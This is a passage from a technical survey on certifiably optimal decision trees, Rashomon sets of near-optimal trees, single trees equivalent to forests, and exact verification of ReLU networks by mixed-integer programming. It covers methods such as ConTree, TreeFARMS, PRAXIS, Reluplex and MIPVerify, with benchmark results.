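A decision tree can split a continuous feature such as age at a threshold between any two neighbouring values in the data. Brita and colleagues count 146,815 possible thresholds in a dataset of 19,020 telescope recordings with ten features. Most dynamic programming methods need yes-or-no features, so users keep only a few thresholds per feature, for example at ten quantiles (cut points that put roughly equal numbers of records in each interval). As with the candidate rules in CORELS, the proof of optimality covers only trees that use those thresholds.

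In tests at depth three, trees optimised over all thresholds were on average 0.7 percentage points more accurate on held-out data than trees optimised over ten quantiles, and 4.7 points more accurate than CART trees. The differences varied a lot between data sets. On a data set of image segments, the average accuracy was 87.1% with all thresholds, 85.2% with ten quantiles and 56.8% with CART. On a data set of raisins, the ten-quantile trees did slightly better than those optimised over all thresholds, which is possible because the proof of optimality covers only the training data.

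Quant-BnB (Mazumder, Meng and Wang, 2022) was the first specialised method to search continuous features directly. It tries splits at quantiles and uses the results to exclude thresholds between them. Suppose the best tree so far makes 100 errors, splitting at age 30 leads to at least 45 errors on the younger side, and splitting at age 50 leads to at least 60 on the older side. Any threshold between 30 and 50 puts everyone under 30 on its younger side and everyone over 50 on its older side, so it leads to at least 105 errors and the search can exclude the whole interval.

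ConTree uses a similar rule along with the similarity bound. If splitting at age 40 leaves at least 130 errors, then moving the threshold past 30 or fewer records cannot bring the total below 100, so the search skips those thresholds too. This check is quick because the data is sorted, so one subtraction gives the number of records that change sides. In tests at depth two, the interval rule alone removed 99.6% of the calls to ConTree's depth-two solver. That solver also relies on sorted data and avoids the table of feature pairs that MurTree needs. The solver made ConTree 320 times faster on average at depth two.

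Xi He questions whether Quant-BnB searches every tree. Quant-BnB and ConTree returned trees for the same data whose errors differed by more than rounding could explain, and a function in Quant-BnB's code that counts possible trees contradicts a lower bound that Xi He derived. Xi He also complains more generally that papers in this field often prove their bounds but not that the search is exhaustive, though a certificate requires both. The evidence is more reassuring at depth two. At that depth, Quant-BnB had the same average training accuracy on 51 data sets (84.31%) as the method of Zou and colleagues, which has a proof of optimality for depth-two trees.

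### Where the proofs stop finishing

The table combines two sets of experiments. Brita and colleagues used 16 data sets with 720 to 196,045 training records and 3 to 27 continuous features, and allowed four hours per run. Tu and Fan used five data sets with 10,459 to 786,363 records, converted to between 230 and 758 yes-or-no features. They split each data set in five ways, for 25 runs at each depth, and allowed ten minutes per run.

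| Method | Features | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quant-BnB | continuous | 15 of 16 proved, in up to 3.7 hours | not supported | not supported |
| ConTree | continuous | 16 of 16 proved, in up to 136 seconds | 12 of 16 proved | 8 of 16 proved |
| DL8.5 | yes-or-no | 14 of 25 finished | 2 of 25 finished | none finished |
| STreeD | yes-or-no | median 98 seconds | median at the time limit | no tree returned |

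Quant-BnB did less well in experiments by Zou and colleagues. Of the 51 data sets with fewer than 10,000 records, it finished 42 at depth three and none at depth four.

As with rule lists, the number of candidate conditions affects solving time more than the number of records does. ConTree took 211 seconds to prove a depth-four tree optimal for 196,045 records of skin colour, but did not finish within four hours for 15,216 telescope recordings. The complete skin data set has only 765 possible thresholds. Tu and Fan isolated this effect by dividing the same continuous features into more or fewer intervals. The median time at depth four was 8 seconds with an average of about 100 yes-or-no features and 445 seconds with about 200, and it reached the ten-minute limit with about 340. At that depth, 100 features allow about 64 million sets of conditions, and 500 allow about 41 billion.

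Depth matters less when there are few features. A set of conditions can include each feature as a yes or a no, or leave it out, so q features allow at most 3^q sets however deep the tree is. This may explain why DL8.5 found optimal trees of depth eight in under three minutes on average for the 51 small data sets of Zou and colleagues, after conversion to yes-or-no features.

ConTree's results at depths five and six are weaker than they look. It proved seven trees optimal at depth six, but all seven classified at least 99.6% of the training records correctly, and six made no errors, so proving those six optimal required no search. ConTree could not finish on harder data sets.

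For data with several hundred candidate conditions, proofs take seconds or minutes at depth three and usually fail to finish at depth four. This is still an improvement on the practical limit that *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gave for about ten minutes of computing, which was thousands of records and tens of yes-or-no features.

### Trading proof for speed

The mildest compromise is to accept a tree that may be slightly worse than the optimum. ConTree's users can ask for a tree whose errors exceed the minimum by at most 1% of the training records, and ConTree still proves that the tree is within this limit. At depth four, this tolerance cut the time for a data set of pulsar candidates from over four hours to 191 seconds, and ConTree finished on 15 of the 16 data sets.

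Stopping the search early can produce a poor tree. ConTree fully optimises the left side of each split before it starts on the right, so an interrupted search may leave the tree lopsided. On a data set of dried beans, the best tree it had found after four hours had a training accuracy of 92.4% with a depth limit of five but 73.7% with a limit of six, although every tree allowed under the smaller limit is also allowed under the larger one.

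Kiossou, Schaus and Nijssen (2026), in *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features*, changed the order of the search to avoid this. The search starts with the choices a greedy method would make and gradually allows more departures from them. After ten minutes at depth five on the telescope data, it reached 84.6% accuracy on held-out records, compared with 82.0% for the greedy C4.5 and 73.2% for ConTree. It can still prove optimality if it runs long enough, but its early passes can't, because they exclude nearby thresholds by treating the best subtree found so far as optimal. ConTree is still better for proving that a shallow tree is optimal.

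Another way to save time is to take guesses from a larger model, such as an ensemble of many small trees. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) adds such guesses to GOSDT. To guess thresholds, the method keeps only those that the ensemble uses. For the telescope data, this left 198 of 146,815 conditions and did not lower the accuracy of depth-three trees. Across all 16 data sets, Brita and colleagues found an average loss of one percentage point. The search can still prove a tree optimal, but only among trees that use the guessed thresholds.

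Guessed lower bounds are riskier because they are valid only if a small tree cannot do better on a subproblem than the ensemble does. If a tree can do better, the bound is too high and the search may discard the best tree. The result is proven optimal only if every guess that affected it was valid, and the search does not check this.

Tu and Fan's Adaptive STreeD solves the problem exactly for about 20 features, keeps those that the best tree uses, replaces the others with new suggestions from greedy trees, and repeats. With so few features, many records become identical, so the method merges them into single weighted records without changing the optimum. At depth four, its median time was 18 seconds, while ordinary STreeD reached the ten-minute limit. When both methods returned a tree at depths two to four, their average training accuracies were within 0.1 percentage points of each other.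 Each finished round proves that no tree using the current 20 or so features is better, but no round covers the full set of features.

Babbar and colleagues' SPLIT restricts the shape of the search instead. For a tree of depth five, it tries every combination of splits in the top two levels and completes each one greedily. It then keeps the best combination and replaces the greedy subtrees below it with optimal ones. Greedy choices are expected to do the most harm near the root, where they affect the most records. With k features, the main term in the running time grows as k³, whereas a full search of depth five may have to consider on the order of k⁵ subproblems. On a bicycle rental dataset, SPLIT took about 10 seconds and GOSDT about 1,000, with similar scores on held-out data.

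The first stage of SPLIT finds the best tree among those that are greedy below the second level, and the second stage can only improve it. The final training score is therefore at least as good as that of a fully greedy tree with the same limits. SPLIT gives no lower bound for depth-five trees in general, so it does not show how far its tree is from the optimum. If an exclusive-or pattern lies below the second level, the greedy completion may miss it, and the search may then choose the wrong splits at the top.

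Zou and colleagues go further and search only one level exhaustively, with greedy subtrees below, then repeat the process at each lower node. The resulting tree is provably optimal at depth two, because the greedy subtrees are single splits, which are themselves optimal. At depth three, the method's training accuracy was about half a percentage point below Quant-BnB's on the 42 data sets that Quant-BnB finished. With further shortcuts, it built depth-eight trees from 60 million records in a little over two hours, but without any proof of how close they are to optimal.

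## What a certificate of optimality leaves open

A certificate of optimality proves that no tree in the class has a better score on the training data. Other trees may score almost as well and use different features. The optimal tree may also do badly on new data. If the tree is meant to explain a more complicated model, optimality does not guarantee that the two models agree.

### Listing every near-optimal tree

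The statistician Leo Breiman used the term "Rashomon effect" for the fact that many different models can fit the same data about equally well. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, make this precise for trees. As in GOSDT, a tree's objective is its training error plus a penalty λ for each leaf. If t* is the best tree in a class T, the Rashomon set is

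R(ε) = { t in T : Obj(t) ≤ (1 + ε) · Obj(t*) }

If the best tree scores 0.30 and ε is 0.05, the set contains every tree that scores 0.315 or less. Babbar and colleagues add ε to the best score instead of multiplying it by 1 + ε, so their set would contain every tree that scores 0.35 or less.

TreeFARMS, the algorithm of Xin and colleagues, was the first to list the whole set for sparse decision trees. It uses GOSDT's search in three steps:

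1. Find the best score and multiply it by 1 + ε to get a threshold.
2. Search again, but discard a subproblem only if its lower bound is above the threshold.
3. Combine the surviving subproblems into every tree that scores at or below the threshold.

Suppose the best tree scores 0.20 and the threshold is 0.22. An ordinary search discards a partial tree with a lower bound of 0.21 because it cannot lead to a better tree, but TreeFARMS keeps it because it may lead to a tree in the set.

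The second search also has to switch off two of GOSDT's rules. Like the conditions on single rules in CORELS, they rely on every split in an optimal tree reducing errors enough to offset the penalty for its extra leaf. A near-optimal tree can contain a split that doesn't, as long as the tree's total objective stays within the threshold.

With λ at 0.01 and ε at 0.10, TreeFARMS found about 265,000 near-optimal trees in 3 seconds for recidivism data with 12 yes-or-no features. For a small benchmark with 169 records and 11 features, it found over 100 million in 46 seconds. A credit-risk data set with 17 features had only about 81,000, but finding them took more than an hour.

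These sets fit in memory because many subtrees have the same score, and TreeFARMS stores them in groups. If a split has 1,000 equally good subtrees on each side, two lists of 1,000 represent a million trees. Some sets are still too large to store. On the recidivism data, lowering λ to 0.005 and raising ε to 0.15 gives about 10¹² trees, so users have to draw random samples.

Training many trees on random samples of the data is a poor substitute for the search. On the recidivism data, the best of three such methods found about 69 members of the set per second, compared with 87,500 for TreeFARMS.

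### Claims about the whole set

Even if the optimal tree tests a feature, another tree with almost the same score may not. To measure how much the near-optimal trees depend on a feature, Xin and colleagues swap its values between records and divide each tree's new objective by its old one. A tree that never tests the feature has a ratio of 1. If the smallest ratio in the set is above 1, every near-optimal tree uses the feature.

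They tried this on a survey that asked drivers whether they would accept a coupon for a bar. Four of the 15 features described how often the person went to bars. Two of these, which marked people who went 1 to 3 times and 4 to 8 times, had far higher smallest and largest ratios than the other 13 features. This supports the claim that every near-optimal tree relies heavily on how often people go to bars, which no single tree could show. The claim holds for trees within 5% of the optimum, built from those 15 features, on those 1,913 records.

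Related features can make such results misleading. The recidivism data encode prior offences as four yes-or-no features, so a tree can drop one and use another instead. A ratio of 1 for one of these features would not show that good trees can ignore prior offences altogether.

Removing a feature and running an optimal search again can prove that every near-optimal tree uses that feature, without computing the full set of those trees. If the best score without the feature is above the threshold, every tree in the set uses it. Measuring how much the trees rely on the feature still requires the set.

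The Rashomon set also shows how much the optimum depends on particular records. Removing 1% of the records changes any tree's error rate by at most 0.01, so the tree that becomes optimal afterwards must have scored within 0.02 of the old optimum on the full data. If the old optimum was 0.30, a Rashomon set with ε of at least 6.7% contains the new optimum, whichever 1% someone removes. Xin and colleagues prove similar results for other measures, such as balanced accuracy, which gives both labels equal weight. A large enough set of trees with near-optimal accuracy must contain every tree with near-optimal balanced accuracy.

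### Faster, but possibly incomplete

*From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that finds most of the set much faster. TreeFARMS discards a split only when a lower bound proves it cannot lead to a tree in the set. PRAXIS quickly builds a good tree for each side of the split and discards the split if the two trees together exceed the threshold. It builds these trees with a method adapted from Babbar and colleagues, which chooses one split at a time by greedily completing the tree below each candidate.

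Suppose the threshold allows 100 errors, ignoring the leaf penalty. If the quick trees make 60 errors on the left and 45 on the right, PRAXIS drops the split, even though the best subtrees might make only 55 and 43. If they make 50 and 45, PRAXIS keeps the split and looks for left subtrees with at most 55 errors. If it then finds a right subtree with only 42 errors, it raises the left side's limit to 58 and searches that side again.

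PRAXIS returns only trees within the threshold, but it may miss some. In exchange, its running time is at most a polynomial multiple of the number of trees in the set, whereas exact methods can take exponential time for each tree they return. The table gives running times for trees of depth five or less, with λ = 0.02 and ε = 0.03. SORTeD is another exact method, and RESPLIT is an earlier approximation by Babbar and colleagues. A dash means the method needed more than 90 hours or more than 200 gigabytes of memory.

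| Data set | Records | Yes-or-no features | PRAXIS | TreeFARMS | SORTeD | RESPLIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recidivism | 4,966 | 44 | 0.09 seconds | 65 seconds | 7 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Diabetes | 253,680 | 33 | 0.8 seconds | 9 minutes | 11 minutes | 49 seconds |
| Adult income | 48,842 | 209 | 4.5 minutes | – | 16 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Customer churn | 5,000 | 472 | 35 seconds | – | 34 hours | 43 minutes |
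| Particle physics | 11 million | 84 | 40 minutes | – | – | – |

Heile and colleagues could compare PRAXIS with the exact set on 22 data sets. At these settings, PRAXIS found on average at least 99.4% of the exact set on every data set, and essentially all of it on 20. With λ at 0.005, the lowest average for any data set was 98.4%.

That is enough for someone who wants to choose a tree that is fair or easy to use. It does not prove a claim about every near-optimal tree, such as that they all use a certain feature, because one of the missing trees could be a counterexample. PRAXIS can refute such a claim by returning a single tree that doesn't use the feature. Heile and colleagues also prove that a slightly modified version of PRAXIS returns every near-optimal tree that is a simple rule list, meaning that each split has a leaf on at least one side.

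PRAXIS is also a fast way to find a single good tree, though it doesn't prove that the tree is optimal, as STreeD does. On every data set where STreeD could compute the optimum (up to 50), the best tree from PRAXIS had the same score. On a data set of news articles, PRAXIS took under three minutes and STreeD took more than twenty hours.

### Decisions that hold for every near-optimal tree

Suppose a restaurant uses a regression tree, which predicts a number, to decide how much food to order. The tree assigns tomorrow to a leaf, and the restaurant uses the past days in that leaf to estimate how demand might vary. Another near-optimal tree may group tomorrow with different past days and lead the restaurant to order a different amount.

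In *Largest Rashomon sets of decision trees for robust contextual optimization*, Bonasera and Pisinger (2026) look for an order that meets chosen targets, such as a limit on expected cost or shortage, under every tree whose loss is within r of the optimum, and they make r as large as possible. A tree affects the decision only through the past days that share a leaf with tomorrow, so trees that group the same past days with tomorrow impose the same requirement.

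Their algorithm therefore does not need to list the trees. It proposes an order and looks for a group of days for which the order would miss a target. If several groups qualify, it takes the one that requires the smallest increase in loss over the optimal tree. To compute that increase, it fixes the path to tomorrow's leaf and uses dynamic programming to complete the rest of the tree as well as possible. It then adds the group to the requirements and proposes a new order.

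On restaurant data, these orders tolerated 17.6% more excess loss on average than orders based on the optimal tree alone, and the average cost of the worst 10% of outcomes was 8.3% lower. Mean cost did not differ significantly. The guarantee covers averages over past days, so it does not protect against demand unlike anything in the data. For deeper trees, finding the optimal tree becomes the bottleneck.

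### Accuracy on new data

Bertsimas and Dunn reported in 2017 that optimal trees were 1 to 2 percentage points more accurate than CART trees on held-out data. Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2021) and Sullivan and colleagues (2024) later found that optimal trees did worse. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) attributes the conflict mainly to limits on depth. Bertsimas and Dunn gave both methods the same limit. Zharmagambetov and colleagues let CART grow trees up to depth 30, but set GOSDT's leaf penalty so high that its trees averaged no more than 3.4 leaves on any data set.

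Van der Linden and colleagues compared optimal trees, built with STreeD, with CART's greedy trees on 109 data sets of up to 100,000 records. They chose the complexity of both kinds of tree by cross-validation, which tests each setting on parts of the training data left out when fitting the tree. With the same depth limit, optimal trees were more accurate on held-out data by an average of 1.3 points at depth three, 1.6 at depth four and 1.7 at depth five. Without a limit, CART was marginally more accurate than optimal trees of depth five, but its trees were five times as large. The gap also varies widely between data sets, and Babbar and colleagues cite earlier work in which it reached 10 points on some.

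On small samples from three large data sets, optimal trees did consistently better than CART trees when their size was tuned. Without tuning, optimal trees of depth three did worse than CART trees of the same depth, which is consistent with an old objection that a more thorough search is more likely to fit noise. Van der Linden and colleagues tried five ways of tuning, including limits on depth or the number of splits and a penalty per leaf, and found no significant difference in accuracy between them. Tuned optimal trees were also less sensitive to artificial noise than CART trees.

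A badly chosen penalty can make a valid certificate useless. GOSDT's developers sometimes set λ, the penalty per leaf, to 1/n to get trees with at most n leaves. With λ at 1/16, a tree with 16 leaves and no errors scores 1. A single leaf that is wrong half the time scores about 0.56, and lower is better, so the search would correctly prove that the error-free tree is not optimal.

Some researchers expected the gap between greedy and optimal trees to close with more data. Van der Linden and colleagues tested this on artificial data that followed a tree of depth three with eight leaves. With the same depth limit, CART levelled off at about 98% accuracy as the data grew. Without a limit it reached 100% but needed 11 leaves. On real electricity data with 10,000 training records, an optimal tree with eight leaves was about as accurate as a CART tree with more than a hundred. CART without a limit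 did better on artificial data with two classes separated by a sloping line, although its trees were again much larger.

The main benefit of optimal trees is therefore accuracy at a given size. Whether this makes a model easier to understand depends on how people respond to size. Babbar and colleagues cite evidence that people find trees with fewer leaves more interpretable. They also cite a finding that people preferred deep trees to shallow ones with the same number of leaves. If that is right, the depth limits that make proofs feasible may exclude some of the most readable trees.

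### A single tree equal to a forest

A small tree can also stand in for a model that is too complicated to read, such as a random forest, which takes a majority vote over many trees. Even if the small tree is optimal on the training data, it may disagree with the forest on other inputs.

Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, find a smallest single tree that makes the same prediction as a given forest on every possible input. The thresholds in the forest cut the input space into boxes, and the forest's prediction is constant inside each box. Let Φ(A) be the depth of the shallowest tree that matches the forest on a block of boxes A. If all the boxes have the same prediction, Φ(A) is 0. Otherwise,

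Φ(A) = min over all splits of [ 1 + max(Φ(A₁), Φ(A₀)) ]

where A₁ and A₀ are the two parts of the block. This recursion resembles the one for optimal trees, but it divides the input space instead of the training records.

With eight features and five thresholds for each, there are about 1.7 million boxes and 38 billion blocks. The algorithm avoids most of them because a larger block never needs a shallower tree than a smaller block inside it. As a threshold moves to the right, the tree depth needed never decreases for the left part and never increases for the right part, so the algorithm can find the best threshold for each feature by repeatedly halving the range. This shortcut does not work for minimising the number of leaves, which takes longer.

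Vidal and colleagues converted forests of ten trees with a maximum depth of three. The figures are averages over ten training sets:

| Data set | Features | Leaves in the forest | Fewest leaves in an equal tree | Time | Leaves after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 9 | 61 | 890 | 23 minutes | 36 |
| Seeds | 7 | 56 | 215 | 6 seconds | 22 |
| Diabetes | 8 | 54 | 170 | 18 seconds | 79 |
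| Credit risk | 17 | 47 | 39 | 0.2 seconds | 16 |
| Recidivism | 12 | 47 | 37 | 0.1 seconds | 31 |
| Pulsars | 8 | 43 | 12 | 0.01 seconds | 13 |

For the pulsar data, a tree with about a dozen leaves makes the same predictions as the forest on every input. The breast cancer result is also useful, because it proves that no small tree can do this for that forest.

Many of the extra leaves cover inputs that are rare or impossible, such as a pregnant man. Vidal and colleagues therefore took the shallowest tree equivalent to the forest and pruned every split that had no training records on one side. The pruned tree still agrees with the forest on every training record, but it is not guaranteed to agree on other inputs. On held-out data, pruning lowered accuracy on the breast cancer dataset from 95.3% to 94.6% and made little difference on the others.

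Finding the smallest tree that always makes the same predictions as a forest is NP-hard, and so is checking that a given tree does so. In tests, the running time grew exponentially with the number of features. A faster version doesn't guarantee the smallest tree, but its tree still matches the forest exactly. It uses an integer-programming solver to prove that the forest's prediction is constant in each leaf. Its trees had 20% more leaves on average than the smallest possible. The faster version took less than a minute on a data set with 130,000 records and 50 features.

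### The largest disagreement between two models

Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, leave both models as they are and compute how far apart their outputs can be:

maximum over x in C of D(f(x), f₀(x))

Here f is the model to be checked, f₀ is a reference model that people already trust, and D measures the difference between their outputs, such as two predicted probabilities. C is the set of inputs to cover, either the whole input space or only the points within some distance of real records. The restricted set leaves out many of the implausible inputs that make born-again trees larger. If f is a forest and f₀ is a small tree meant to explain it, the maximum is the explanation's largest error on C.

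The calculation is easy for two decision trees. Each leaf has a constant output, so only pairs of leaves that overlap within C need to be compared. Trees with 20 and 30 leaves need at most 600 comparisons. An additive model sums one function per feature, so maximising each function separately gives the model's highest output within a leaf of the reference tree.

A forest is harder because its output depends on one leaf from every tree, and the number of overlapping combinations can be very large. Wei and colleagues search these combinations with branch and bound, which gives lower and upper bounds on the largest disagreement even if they stop early. On income data, the upper bound fell as they added trees to the forest, so a more complicated forest did not deviate further from the reference.

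A large disagreement does not show which model is wrong. In a mortgage example, the reference tree gave a low chance of approval to applicants whose debt payments exceeded 52% of their income. An additive model gave some of them a much higher chance because they had requested preapproval, and Wei and colleagues suggest that an expert might prefer the tree's prediction. Elsewhere, the tree gave a whole group the same 65% chance, while the additive model sensibly distinguished between stronger and weaker applicants. On the income data, the search found a narrow range of capital losses where an additive model's prediction dropped sharply, and the drop was probably accidental.

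These methods require a model that can be split into simple pieces. For neural networks, Wei and colleagues could offer only a general black-box search, whose guarantee relies on assumptions about how smoothly the outputs vary.

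## Encoding a neural network as an exact optimisation problem

A ReLU network is linear once we know which neurons are on (passing their input through) and which are off (outputting zero). But n neurons have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, so checking each pattern separately only works for tiny networks. The alternative is to describe all the patterns in a single optimisation problem and search them with branch and bound.

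### The verification problem

A verification problem consists of a network, a region of inputs and a property to prove or refute with a counterexample. Verifiers search for a counterexample and prove the property if they can show that none exists (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*). The most widely studied property is local robustness, which means that a classifier gives the same label to every input close to a given one. For an image, the region might contain every version in which no pixel changes by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

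To prove robustness, a verifier can take the correct label's score minus a rival label's score, minimise this difference over the region, and check that the minimum is above zero. A classifier with ten labels needs up to nine of these minimisations, one for each rival.

A network with two neurons is enough to show the difficulty:

f(x) = ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(x), for x between −1 and 1

Below 0 both neurons output zero, so f is 0. Between 0 and 0.5 only the second neuron is on, and f is −x. Above 0.5 both are on, and f is −0.5. The true minimum is therefore −0.5, so f is above −0.6 everywhere in the region, which a verifier has to prove without using a graph.

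### One binary variable per neuron

Let s be a neuron's input and y = max(0, s) its output. Suppose we know limits l and u such that s stays between them for every input in the region, with l below zero and u above it. Add a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and require:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ s
- y ≤ u · a
- y ≤ s − l · (1 − a)

If a is 0, the constraint y ≤ u · a forces y to be 0, and y ≥ s then requires s to be at most zero. If a is 1, the last constraint becomes y ≤ s, so y = s, and y ≥ 0 requires s to be at least zero. These are the two cases of ReLU. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves that the constraints match ReLU exactly whenever the limits are valid.

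An invalid limit can make the verifier unsound. If someone set u to 0.8 for ReLU(x) in the example, the constraints would have no solution for x above 0.8, so the solver would never find a counterexample there. Limits that are wider than necessary are safe, but they slow the search.

The weighted sums between layers are already linear, so the whole network can be written as a mixed-integer program. In the example, the solver minimises y₁ − y₂ with two binary variables, which have four combinations. With both neurons off, the minimum is 0. With only the second on, or with both on, it is −0.5. The first neuron cannot be on alone, because x would have to be at least 0.5 and at most 0. The overall minimum is −0.5, which proves that f is above −0.6.

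Many neurons need no binary variable. If l is at least zero, y always equals s, and if u is at most zero, y is always 0. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, call such neurons stable and use binary variables only for the unstable ones. In the example, shrinking the region to x between 0.6 and 1 makes both neurons stable. The network is then linear on the region, so no search over binary variables is needed.

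### The triangle relaxation

If a can take any value between 0 and 1, the problem becomes an ordinary linear program, which is much easier to solve. The two constraints that contain a then combine into one:

y ≤ u(s − l) / (u − l)

Together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ s, this confines the point (s, y) to the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The graph of ReLU runs along the triangle's two lower sides, so the relaxed minimum is a lower bound on the true minimum.

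In the example, the second neuron has limits −1 and 1, so the triangle allows y₂ to be as high as (x + 1)/2. The linear program's solution is at x = 0.5, where the first neuron can still output 0 and y₂ can be 0.75, although the real second neuron outputs 0.5. The relaxed solution has a₂ = 0.75, as if the neuron were three-quarters on. The resulting lower bound on f is −0.75, which is too low to prove that f is above −0.6, even though f is above −0.6.

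Wider limits make the triangle larger and the bound worse. With limits of −10 and 10 on the second neuron, y₂ could be as high as (x + 10)/2, and the bound would fall to −5.25 for the same network and region.

The triangle is the smallest convex region that contains a single neuron's graph, so the remaining error comes from treating the neurons separately. The relaxation pushes y₁ down and y₂ up without fully accounting for their dependence on the same x. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) calls this limit the convex relaxation barrier. Constraints that involve several neurons at once can overcome it, but they require more computation.

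### Reluplex

In 2017, verifiers built for neural networks could handle a single hidden layer of about 10 to 20 neurons. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reached 300 neurons by extending the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex keeps all the linear equations true while letting some variables go outside their limits, and corrects those variables one by one.

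Reluplex also temporarily allows a neuron's output y to differ from the value its input s requires. If s is currently 0.2 and y is 0.5, it can raise s to 0.5 or lower y to 0.2, then fix any other constraints this breaks. It splits a neuron into its on and off cases only after adjusting that neuron five times in this way.

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLU neurons and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft. Splitting every neuron into active and inactive cases would give about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, but splitting about 10% of the neurons often determined the state of all the others.

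For one set of situations with another aircraft directly ahead, Reluplex took about eight hours to prove that none of the 42 networks tested would advise "clear of conflict". Checking a property about distant, slower aircraft took 110 hours and 1.5 million splits for 41 networks, and timed out for four more. Another query found an input for which a network contradicted the lookup table it was meant to replace.

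Mixed-integer solving looked unpromising at the time. The commercial solver Gurobi solved three of eight simple queries in about a second each and timed out after four hours on the other five. Its logs showed that it failed whenever it had to split cases. Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds.

### Why verification is NP-complete

Katz and colleagues also argued that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. Their proof turns a well-known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a verification problem. In 3-SAT, the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause in a list, where a clause has three terms, such as "A or B or not C". The translation works as follows:

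1. Make each variable an input of the network, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not C" becomes 1 − C.
2. Turn a clause with terms p, q and r into 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r). This equals 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is.
3. Add up the clauses to get the output.

When every input is 0 or 1, the output can equal the number of clauses only if some choice of inputs satisfies every clause. A verifier that always answered quickly would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

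The difficulty is that a network's inputs can be fractions. Setting A, B and C to one third satisfies the network's version of "A or B or C", although none of them is true. Katz and colleagues added neurons that were supposed to force each input close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, showed that these neurons let fractions through, and replaced them with

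ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½

which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. They also repaired the other half of the proof, which has to show that a counterexample is easy to check. The original argument took for granted that some counterexample can be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange used the neurons' on-off states as the evidence instead, because a linear program can recover a suitable input from them.

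The theorem therefore stands, and they proved that the problem remains hard with a single hidden layer. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) proved that, under a standard assumption, no exact verifier runs in polynomial expected time for every network, even after random noise is added to the weights. This result does not imply that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

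### MIPVerify and the value of tight limits

Later in 2017, Tjeng and colleagues introduced MIPVerify, which made mixed-integer solving competitive. It focuses mainly on finding good bounds before the search begins.

Interval arithmetic is the least computationally demanding way to get limits. It combines the extremes of each term. In the example, ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5 and ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, so their difference lies between −1 and 0.5. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) notes that such limits are loose because they ignore dependencies between neurons. Minimising and maximising the same difference over the triangle relaxation gives tighter limits of −0.75 and 0.25.

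Suppose a neuron in the next layer receives f(x) + 0.8. Interval arithmetic puts its input between −0.2 and 1.3, so the neuron would need a binary variable. The linear programs put it between 0.05 and 1.05, which proves that the neuron is always on. Linear programs are slow to solve, so MIPVerify solves them only for neurons that interval arithmetic leaves unstable.

Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect on a network with 4,804 ReLU neurons that classifies handwritten digits, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1. MIPVerify took an average of 3.5 seconds per image, including 0.08 seconds for the search. When they computed the limits for all possible images instead of the small region around each one, the average search took 56 seconds. When they used limits of −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u, as several earlier verifiers had, the average total rose to 4,598 seconds.

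MIPVerify determined exactly how many test images were vulnerable for this network. A strong attack had found errors for 4.11% of the images, and the best earlier proof showed only that at most 5.82% were vulnerable. MIPVerify found a counterexample for 4.38% and proved that the rest had none. Checking the full test set took about ten hours on eight processors. On a related task, finding the smallest change that makes a network misclassify a digit, MIPVerify was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex.

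The largest network verified had 107,496 neurons, and the solver ran out of time on only 0.31% of the images. The network is less impressive than its size suggests, because it misclassified 73% of the test images before they were altered, and each of those misclassified images is already a counterexample.

The total number of neurons was a poor guide to the time needed. The table gives averages per image for five digit classifiers, again with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. "Labels ruled out" counts the labels that could not win given the limits alone.

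| Network and training | ReLU neurons | Unstable neurons | Labels ruled out | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional, trained with a linear relaxation | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46 seconds |
| Small convolutional, trained with a linear relaxation | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 seconds |
| Small convolutional, trained on adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 136 seconds |
| Fully connected, trained on adversarial examples | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.7 seconds |
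| Fully connected, trained with a semidefinite relaxation | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312 seconds |

The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, but one took almost 40 times as long as the other. The slowest network in the table has only 500 neurons, but most of them are unstable, and the limits ruled out none of its labels.

### Unstable neurons and the worst case

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) points out that the weights are constants in these encodings, while the neurons' states are the binary variables. Extra weights make each linear program larger without adding cases, whereas each extra unstable neuron can double the number of cases. With k unstable neurons, fixing all their states leaves at most 2ᵏ linear programs, about a thousand for ten neurons and a billion for thirty. Sälzer and Lange accordingly prove that verification takes polynomial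 time if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit.

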